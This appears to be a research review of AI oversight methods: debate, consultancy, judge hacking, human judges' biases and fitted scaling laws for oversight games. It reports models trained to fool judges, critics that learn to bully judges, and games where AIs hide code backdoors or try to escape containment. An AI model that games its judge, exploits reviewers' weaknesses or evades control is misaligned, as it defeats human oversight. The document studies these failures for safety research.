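The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it could find an error. In the long debates it often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer respond. When a copy of the Qwen model replaced Llama as judge, the critic learned the same habits more slowly. That judge was almost perfect at the start, and accuracy rose by similar amounts under every protocol.

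Training only compares answers to the same problem, so the proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse. If the critic lowers every answer's score by the same amount, the better answers still score highest. In the invented figures below, the proposer is right 80% of the time, and right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the problems.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC | Extra reward for being right |
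|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Critic has learned to bully the judge | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 20% | undefined | 0 |
| No critic, proposer has hacked the judge | 98% | 96% | 79% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The bullied judge is wrong more often than not, but a right answer still earns six times as much reward as a wrong one, so the proposer has a strong incentive to solve the problem correctly. In the last row, the judge's verdicts are correct 79% of the time, yet a right answer earns almost no more than a wrong one. If the critic always wins, the reward doesn't depend on the answer at all. Something like this may have happened when Kenton et al. set no word limit and accuracy collapsed.

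A judge that gives in to pressure can still be good enough to train the proposer, but its verdicts would badly mislead anyone who used them to decide whether to trust an answer.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
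| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer with the extra round | Critic |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |
| Accuracy with a critic | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Judge with a critic | Stayed reliable | Rejected more correct answers |

The tighter limit on the critic probably explains much of the difference between the judges, because Kenton's critics also took over when they could write freely. The choice of problems may explain some of the rest. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think led Wells's team to cap its reasoning at 768 tokens. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within the cap. A model still improving in this way may also have less need to hack the judge, which would help explain why accuracy rose even without a critic.

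The results from Wells and colleagues are preliminary. The curves come from one run per protocol, and the team had spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the consultancy instructions. The team suggested penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an attack was baseless, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, but had not yet tested either idea.

### Is it the gap or the judge?

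When Kenton's team weakened its judge, it also widened the gap in skill between the judge and the model. Either change could have made judge hacking easier. If the gap matters, every fixed judge becomes less safe as AIs improve, but if only the judge's own skill matters, a good enough judge might hold up against a much stronger AI.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training different models against different judges. The trained models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion. Wang tested 12 model-judge pairs, without critics. The judge read a solution to a school word problem and answered yes or no without reasoning first.

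Wang measured a judge's skill by the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The depth of judge hacking was the share of the possible damage that training did. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at the start and $f$ the share it accepts later, then

$$\text{depth}=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

A judge that goes from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86% has a depth of about 0.81.

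"Gap" in this study mostly means the judge's lead over the model, the reverse of the gap in scalable oversight. Wang calculated the lead from the judge's skill $s$ and the model's accuracy $a$, as $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. In the main comparison, a judge with a larger lead didn't hold out longer, as it should have if the lead were what protects a judge.

| Model in training | Judge | Judge's skill | Judge's lead | Step at which depth reached 0.5 | Final depth |
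|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |

The judge with the larger lead was won over 3.5 times sooner. This ratio depends on the threshold, because the 7-billion-parameter judge settled just below 0.5 on average. At a threshold of 0.3, the ratio was 2.6. The ordering was the same for another pair of judges, also chosen in advance.

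Across all 12 pairs, hacking was shallower when the judge was more skilled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. These results favour the judge's skill as the explanation but don't settle the question. The lead is calculated from the skill, so the two are correlated, and with 12 pairs Wang couldn't show that one correlation was stronger than the other.

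A judge's skill in this study also depends on the model it grades, so a stronger AI can lower that skill without any change in the judge. All four judges that Wang tested with both models were worse at grading the larger one, and one of them fell from 74% to 68%. But the larger model didn't hack its judges more deeply. With three of the four judges its depth was slightly lower, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a model five times larger did about the same damage under selection. Each comparison covers only two model sizes.

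Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged. It was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the model's 61%, and it came from a different generation of models. The model learned to hack it almost completely, to a depth of 0.98. But the same model also hacked a judge of its own size to a depth of 0.97, so the smaller judge could not have done noticeably worse. The study therefore doesn't cleanly test a judge weaker than the AI, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to address.

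Size alone was a poor guide to how well a judge would hold up. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Skill may also be a poor guide when developers have trained the judge specially for grading. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge trained this way was more accurate than the model it was built from, but also easier to exploit. Wang's judges were all general-purpose models.

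Training against these judges hardly improved the models' accuracy. No pair gained more than four points on held-out problems, and training against a judge with 1 billion parameters lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 33% to 2%. When the reward was based on true answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain. Kenton's proposer got better before it got worse, whereas Wang's models mostly learned to fool the judge, so the two studies may not be measuring the same process.

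### Answers that become more convincing

Many of the answers that fooled Wang's judges contained no obvious trick. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training can produce many wrong answers that the judge accepts. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and training rewarded the answers it accepted. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. This inflation didn't appear when training rewarded correct answers instead.

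The new errors also fooled models that had no part in the training. Each judge in the table graded the model's wrong answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

These attacks worked on several judges at once. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained the model against such a panel, it learned to satisfy all three judges. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

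The inflation appeared in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. There is also less room for it as the AI gets better at the task, unless people give it harder questions too, because the share of answers accepted can exceed the share that are right by at most the share that are wrong. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time, and the share accepted was less than 9 points higher.

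Something similar can happen outside mathematics. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their accuracy on a set of medical research questions fell from 51% to 21%. They had learned to copy passages from the documents, and a judge checking whether answers are faithful to their sources would rate those copied answers highly. The rewards came from simple measures of word overlap, not from a judge, so this is only indirect evidence about training on verdicts. A formatting penalty of the kind developers use against such gaming raised the copying rate from 27% without the penalty to 99% with it.

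Zhou's remedy was to have the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's. In a test on 128 problems, a judge told to recalculate the answer while checking still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to an answer first cut this to 1%, even though it could see the model's solution throughout. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the solution, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the training reward.

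Zhou's remedy, having the judge commit to its own answer first, works only when the judge can solve the problem. The Qwen3-4B judge got 93% of these problems right on its own once it could reason. In a test on programming problems, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge that can solve only one problem in ten would reject most correct answers for failing to match its own, so the remedy can't replace a critic once the AI is far more capable than its judge.

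## Human judges

All the judges in those training experiments were models, and a model can be a poor substitute for a human judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge the same claims as their human participants, under the same protocols. GPT-4o agreed with the person's verdict in 68% of debates but only 52% of consultancies, about the rate expected by chance.

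People also have their own weaknesses as judges. They hold opinions about the question, they tire and skim, and they may assume that an AI knows better than they do. In theory, a deceiver can succeed by exploiting just one kind of mistake that its judge makes reliably. Experimenters therefore have to find out which mistakes people make, which they can't learn by testing models.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

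Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. People on either side could misjudge some of them, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant with an assigned answer, and then gave a second verdict. The judge could question the AIs, which could cite sources.

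Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The 10-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 896 verdicts came from 68 people, so they are less informative than verdicts from 896 different judges would be.

According to the published counts, judges in consultancy sided with 84% of the consultants who argued for the right answer, but also with 63% of those who argued for the wrong one. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

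Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges but by only 5 among sceptics, and the 5-point lead isn't statistically significant. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, because a regression that allowed for repeated verdicts from the same person didn't establish that debate's advantage differed between them (p = 0.13).

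Judges' stated probabilities were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after listening to a single consultant.

If GPT-4o had chosen its own answers and judges had still accepted right and wrong ones at the rates they did, consultancy would have exceeded debate's 70.1% once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because judges may find an AI's own mistakes harder to spot.

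### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 made all the arguments. Each of the 507 participants judged only one dispute, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built supersonic aircraft. The team kept the numbers who chose correctly and incorrectly roughly equal. Participants then answered a narrower question whose wrong answer fitted the wrong general statement. In the aircraft example, the question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and gave up. They answered again after the debate or consultancy.

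| What participants went through | People | Right before | Right after | p, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

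The main result is the 16-point gain in the second row, but that group started unusually low, which left more people to correct. The next two groups had read the same kind of debate and hadn't yet discussed it. Across all three groups, the share of the 324 people who were right rose from 48% to 59%. That 10-point gain is probably the better estimate. It is well beyond chance, since 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 switched away from it.

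Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues tested each protocol against its own starting point, but a significant gain in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The final accuracies were 57.6% and 48.8%, and a standard test on the published counts gives about a one in four probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance in groups this small. With all 324 debate readers included, the probability is about one in ten.

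The two protocols differed mainly in how often they misled people who started with the right answer. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 41% were corrected after consultancy and 35% after debate. But 44% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 16% after debate. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern among their mainstream judges. Consultancy also raised confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but accuracy did not improve.

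In the main debate group, accuracy among people who held the wrong general belief rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. The questions were also simple in structure, and judges were limited by missing facts rather than by an inability to follow a long chain of reasoning, so we can infer little from the results about how well a person would judge a proof or a large program. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from published sources, and no domain expert checked them.

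### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
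| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not quite significantly. Its accuracy fell slightly more under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Two other small open models also lost accuracy, but only Gemma's drop was significant.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. The contrast arises partly because the larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve. They still finished far more accurate than the people.

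To create more room for change, the team instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, both significantly, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. But the team had told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons, so a model that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

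Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models may be too weak to evaluate Opus's arguments. The human judges are harder to fit into this account because they knew less about the subjects than any of the models and still benefited. This may be because knowing little about a subject is a different handicap from being bad at weighing arguments. Gemma seems to have been bad at weighing arguments, since it began with a fair amount of knowledge and the debaters persuaded it to abandon much of what it knew.

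### Votes and discussions

The most accurate human verdicts came from votes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028), but they came mostly from the debate rather than the vote. In much the same pool of judges, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added about one point.

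If mistakes were independent, a majority should have been right about 67% of the time, but people who share a misconception tend to make the same error. Groups in which most members held the correct general belief were right 83% of the time, compared with only 42% for the other groups.

Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking with two models instead of other people raised accuracy by about three points, but the increase wasn't significant.

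Panels of models gained little from voting either. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which isn't a significant change. Requiring the three to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), in panels of seven judges with different models and personas, though it's unclear which of those two differences helped. Panels of seven identical models got slightly worse.

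### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

The debaters in these studies had no special training in persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* added a rhetorical device to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The debates were about four detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts.

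There were four devices:

- anchoring, which uses early information to colour how the judge sees later evidence
- logical fallacies, such as presenting two options as the only ones
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length

The team wrote 64 debates with a device and four without. Half of the 64 favoured the truthful side. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

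The rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). In a debate that would otherwise split people evenly, the side with the device would get about 59% of the verdicts. Each device appeared equally often on the right and wrong sides, so the shift comes from the rhetoric rather than from which side was right.

No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each came from only a fraction of the judges, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to the added content rather than the length. Most debate experiments already impose a word limit, which would prevent debaters from using extra length to persuade.

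Before any person saw the debates, six models judged them. The team kept a debate only if the device persuaded at least one model and turned none against the debater using it, and otherwise had the debate rewritten. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate how much ordinary jargon or padding sways people. The effect of a trained deceiver could easily be larger, because training would select much harder and could select for what works on the actual judge. But training would teach both debaters the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out. The experiment tested only one-sided use.

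Spotting a device may make people less likely to be persuaded by it. The 88 participants who identified the side that used one had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified the side after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The team attributes the gap to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

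### Trusting an AI that is usually right

In the two *Confirmation bias* experiments, the AI chose its own answers, which were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was mostly but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

In one experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate without replies. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, and the arguments had no statistically significant overall benefit. The group without arguments did significantly worse than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. But in an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong (p < 0.001), which are the questions oversight exists for.

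The other experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes, or about 1,700 hours in total. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, no more often than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%.

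Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as confirmation. In the second wave of the experiment, a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions failed to help partly because many of them were poor. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

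The team also reexamined a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and did worse in longer conversations. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

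*Confirmation bias*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, reported that its team knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Neither Carro's experiment nor Rahman's is such a test, because both assigned consultants a side to argue.

### A curve with few points

In three studies, human judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, by a similar margin each time. The difference was 10 percentage points in the hidden-story tests by Khan's team, 10 in Rahman's study and 9 in Carro's. Across these studies, the debaters improved from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, while judges' accuracy with debate fell from 88% to 70% to 58%.

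These studies are too different to combine into a single trend. Khan's judges had quotations that software had verified, Rahman's had citations to scientific sources, and Carro's had to take most claims on trust. The studies with stronger debaters also gave judges less to check, so the falling accuracy may have nothing to do with the AI's strength. The steady lead is encouraging because it held up across very different tasks and people, but it is hard to interpret because no one kept those fixed while making the AI stronger.

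Comparisons within a single study offer little evidence either. Michael's team compared GPT-4 with skilled people, and Khan's team tried a handful of debaters from a similar generation of models. Both studies used stories hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues used judges' initial confidence as a rough proxy for the gap between judge and AI. Less confident judges gained about four points more from debate, but the difference wasn't significant.

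A proper curve for human judges would need the same questions and the same pool of judges for each of several AIs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% accuracy would take about 350 independent verdicts per protocol with each AI. Testing two protocols with five AIs would therefore take 3,500 verdicts, or about 640 hours at the 11 minutes that Rahman's sessions averaged. That is well under half the time the freelancers spent checking GPT-4's answers.

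## Fitted scaling laws and what they predict for larger gaps

Scaling curves for oversight are missing for human judges, but Engels and colleagues fitted some in early 2025 with models in every role. They had 14 models oversee one another in four games. The models ranged in ability from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. For each game, they fitted one line for overseers and one for their opponents, relating skill at the game to general ability. They then extended the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a much stronger AI.

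### From general ability to skill at one game

Each game has an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversary. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. By the standard Elo formula, an overseer rated $E_G$ beats an adversary rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The team chose the ratings that best reproduced the win rates across all pairs of models.

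Engels and colleagues then related each rating to the model's general ability $g$, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, the public site where people vote on chatbots' replies. They assumed a curve with a plateau at each end:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

- $E_1$ is the rating of a player with too little ability to play the game at all.
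- $g_1$ is the general ability at which players start to improve.
- $\alpha$ is the slope, the number of points gained at the game for each extra point of general ability.
- $g_2$ is the general ability beyond which more makes no difference.
- $E_2$ is the highest rating anyone reaches, which equals $E_1+\alpha(g_2-g_1)$.

A toddler playing chess is below $g_1$. Two players who never make a mistake at noughts and crosses are above $g_2$, because they always draw, however clever they are.

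The team first tried the curve on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play it. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, because they can always answer the opponent's move with one that makes the two add up to 5. Once a model finds this rule, more ability doesn't help it. The ratings followed the expected shape, although some of the weaker models didn't fit it well.

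In most games, the models may all be on one part of the curve. The team therefore compared a straight line with versions that had a lower plateau, an upper plateau or both. They kept a plateau only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

### Debate and three other games

The debate game closely follows the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues and reuses their instructions. The experimenters assign opposing answers to two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice opens, Bob replies, and they continue for three rounds, each seeing everything written so far. The judge then reads the transcript and picks a side. The debaters and the judge all reason before they write. If the question is about a text, the judge can't see the text.

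The team took 20 questions from each of four datasets used in 2024: TruthfulQA, QuALITY, BoolQ and PrOntoQA. Thirteen of the 14 models took part, each as both judge and debater, making 169 pairings. The judge wins if it chooses the right answer, and otherwise the debaters win.

On TruthfulQA, which supplied the main result, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, both sets of ratings were mostly flat.

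The other games test different kinds of oversight. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify the hidden deceiver among its members. In Backdoor Code, an adversary hides malicious behaviour in a program and a reviewer tries to spot it. In Wargames, a role-play, one AI tries to escape from a company while another tries to contain it.

| Game | Overseers' ratings, as general ability rises | Adversaries' ratings, as general ability rises |
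|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rise | Stay flat |
| Mafia | Rise | Rise, less steeply |
| Backdoor Code | Rise slightly | Rise steeply |
| Wargames | Rise | Stay mostly flat |

In Backdoor Code, extra ability helps the attacker much more than the reviewer, which makes it look the most worrying. But the stronger attackers did better only because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

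### Why the debaters' line is flat

Engels and colleagues find the flat line promising because it suggests that a judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. They also call it an expected result of setting debaters against each other, and much of the flatness does follow from how the game works.

Each win rate is for one judge and one debating model, which argues both sides. A more persuasive model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. In the formula Khan's team used for hidden-story debates, equal gains on both sides cancel out. If a model's rating is 150 points higher when it argues for the truth, the judge is right 70% of the time however persuasive the model is, and the debaters' line in Engels and colleagues' graph stays flat.

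The format doesn't guarantee a flat line, however. The line would rise if extra ability helped the dishonest side more, and fall if it helped the honest side more. Khan's team found that honest debaters gained more on QuALITY, which should make the line fall. Engels and colleagues found no fall on QuALITY, but they used only 20 questions. A judge that is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on a set that small. Each judge saw debates by 13 models, but that doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the questions were the same every time.

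The flat line therefore supports only the conclusion that the advantage of arguing for the truth didn't change noticeably across these models. That conclusion doesn't cover debates in which the dishonest side is stronger. If the honest debater in the example above were 200 points weaker than its opponent, the judge's accuracy would fall from 70% to 43%.

Engels and colleagues didn't test consultancy, in which the AI has no opponent whose improvement could offset its own. Fitting a line for consultants on the same questions would show how much of debate's apparent robustness comes from having an opponent.

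The judges' rising line is also less informative than it looks, partly because a more capable judge would get more of the TruthfulQA questions right without reading a debate. The line also shows what happens when a judge is replaced with a better one. A person overseeing ever stronger AIs stays equally capable, so any change in their accuracy depends only on the debaters' line.

If that line is flat, the judge's accuracy depends only on the judge, and the capability gap has no effect of its own. That would fit Wang's evidence that the judge's skill may matter more, but Wang interprets the model as support for the opposite view, that the gap drives judge hacking.

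### A chain of overseers

Nested oversight is a way to keep the overseer from falling behind by upgrading it in steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the AI that people want to use. Each step is easier than overseeing the final AI directly, but the whole process fails if any step fails.

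Let $\Delta_g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and $\Delta_d$ the gap between their ratings at the game. If both lines have a slope of 1 and the chain has $n$ equal steps, every step succeeds with the same probability, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$p_n=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n)/400}}\right)^n$$

Suppose the general gap is 500 points and the gap at the game is 300. An adversary with the same general ability as the first overseer would then be 500 points weaker at the game than the final AI, and so 200 points weaker than the overseer. The overseer's advantage makes short steps easier.

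| Steps | Adversary's lead at each step, in points | Success rate of each step | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best here. With three, each step is more likely to succeed than fail, but the chance that all of them succeed is lower than with two. Even the two-step chain fails more than 80% of the time, because the overseer's 200-point lead is too small. With that lead, the overseer beats an adversary of equal general ability only 76% of the time, and adding steps cannot raise the success rate of any step above that.

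A larger head start for the overseer makes success much more likely. If the general gap is 1,500 points and the gap at the game is 500, one step succeeds 5% of the time and a chain of eight succeeds 93% of the time. But in such a game, an overseer would beat an adversary of equal general ability 99.7% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that when overseers have an overwhelming advantage, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_g\ln(10)/400$, or about one for every 174 points of the general gap $\Delta_g$. If the overseer has no head start, meaning the two gaps are equal, one step is best.

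Debate has fallen well short of 99.7% in every test of similarly capable models. In the hidden-story experiments by Khan's team, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself and chose the right answer 76% of the time. At that rate, a chain of two steps would succeed 58% of the time.

The success rate of a single verdict also can't simply be converted into the success rate of a step in a debate chain. The judge wins a game by giving one correct verdict, but a step succeeds only if the stronger model can then be trusted to oversee the next one. A developer would train that model on many thousands of verdicts, and the result would depend on how many were wrong and whether the mistakes followed a pattern that the model could learn.

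Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that errors could compound or partly cancel out along a chain. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 42.9% of the time, so the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the steps never succeeded together, to 42.9%, if they always did.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims, and choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but didn't reduce their shared blind spot.

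If this similarity means that successive overseers tend to succeed on the same cases, the whole chain succeeds more often than the formula predicts. But it may also lead each overseer to miss errors that it would have made itself, which lowers the success rate of every step. Most pairings in Engels and colleagues' games joined models from different developers, while neighbouring models in a real chain would probably come from the same one. The fitted lines may therefore understate how much these missed errors lower the success rate.

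### The forecasts for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then applied their formula to the fitted lines, using the best number of steps for each game. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

Debate has by far the highest forecast success rate of the four games, but that rate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random players almost never win the other three games. The four games are also different tasks, so we can't tell from their ranking which protocol would work best on any one of them.

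Nesting can do little to improve the debate forecast. If stronger debaters are no harder to judge than weaker ones, the first step of a chain is as hard as judging the final AI directly, and each further step adds another chance to fail. The 51.7% is therefore roughly the accuracy of the first judge in the chain, which was close to guessing to begin with. That is little evidence of whether a wider gap makes oversight worse.

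A forecast for "a gap of 400" is also incomplete unless it gives the overseer's starting level, because when the two lines have different slopes, success depends on that level as well as on the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, attackers gain more from general ability than reviewers do, so a 400-point gap between two very capable models would be more dangerous than one between two weak models.

Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if developers must repeat the process regularly and a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each round of oversight succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of still being in control after $k$ rounds is $s^k$. With a success rate of 51.7%, that chance is about half after one round. For it to still be 50% after 50 rounds, each round would have to succeed 98.6% of the time.

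### Extending the lines beyond the data

The 14 models had Chatbot Arena scores between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. A gap of 400 is therefore wider than any the team could observe. It is also wide compared with gaps between newer models. In a 2026 snapshot of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and Mistral Small, an open model from January 2025, scored 1274, a difference of 232 points.

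A 400-point gap means only that voters would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times in eleven, so neither model need be superhuman. Voters have the same limits as other human judges. If one reply contains a correct proof that they can't follow and another contains a subtle mistake, their votes may not reflect the difference. An AI could therefore become much better at reasoning, or at deception, while its score hardly changed. Nobody knows what score a superhuman system would get, so it isn't clear how far the fitted lines should be extended.

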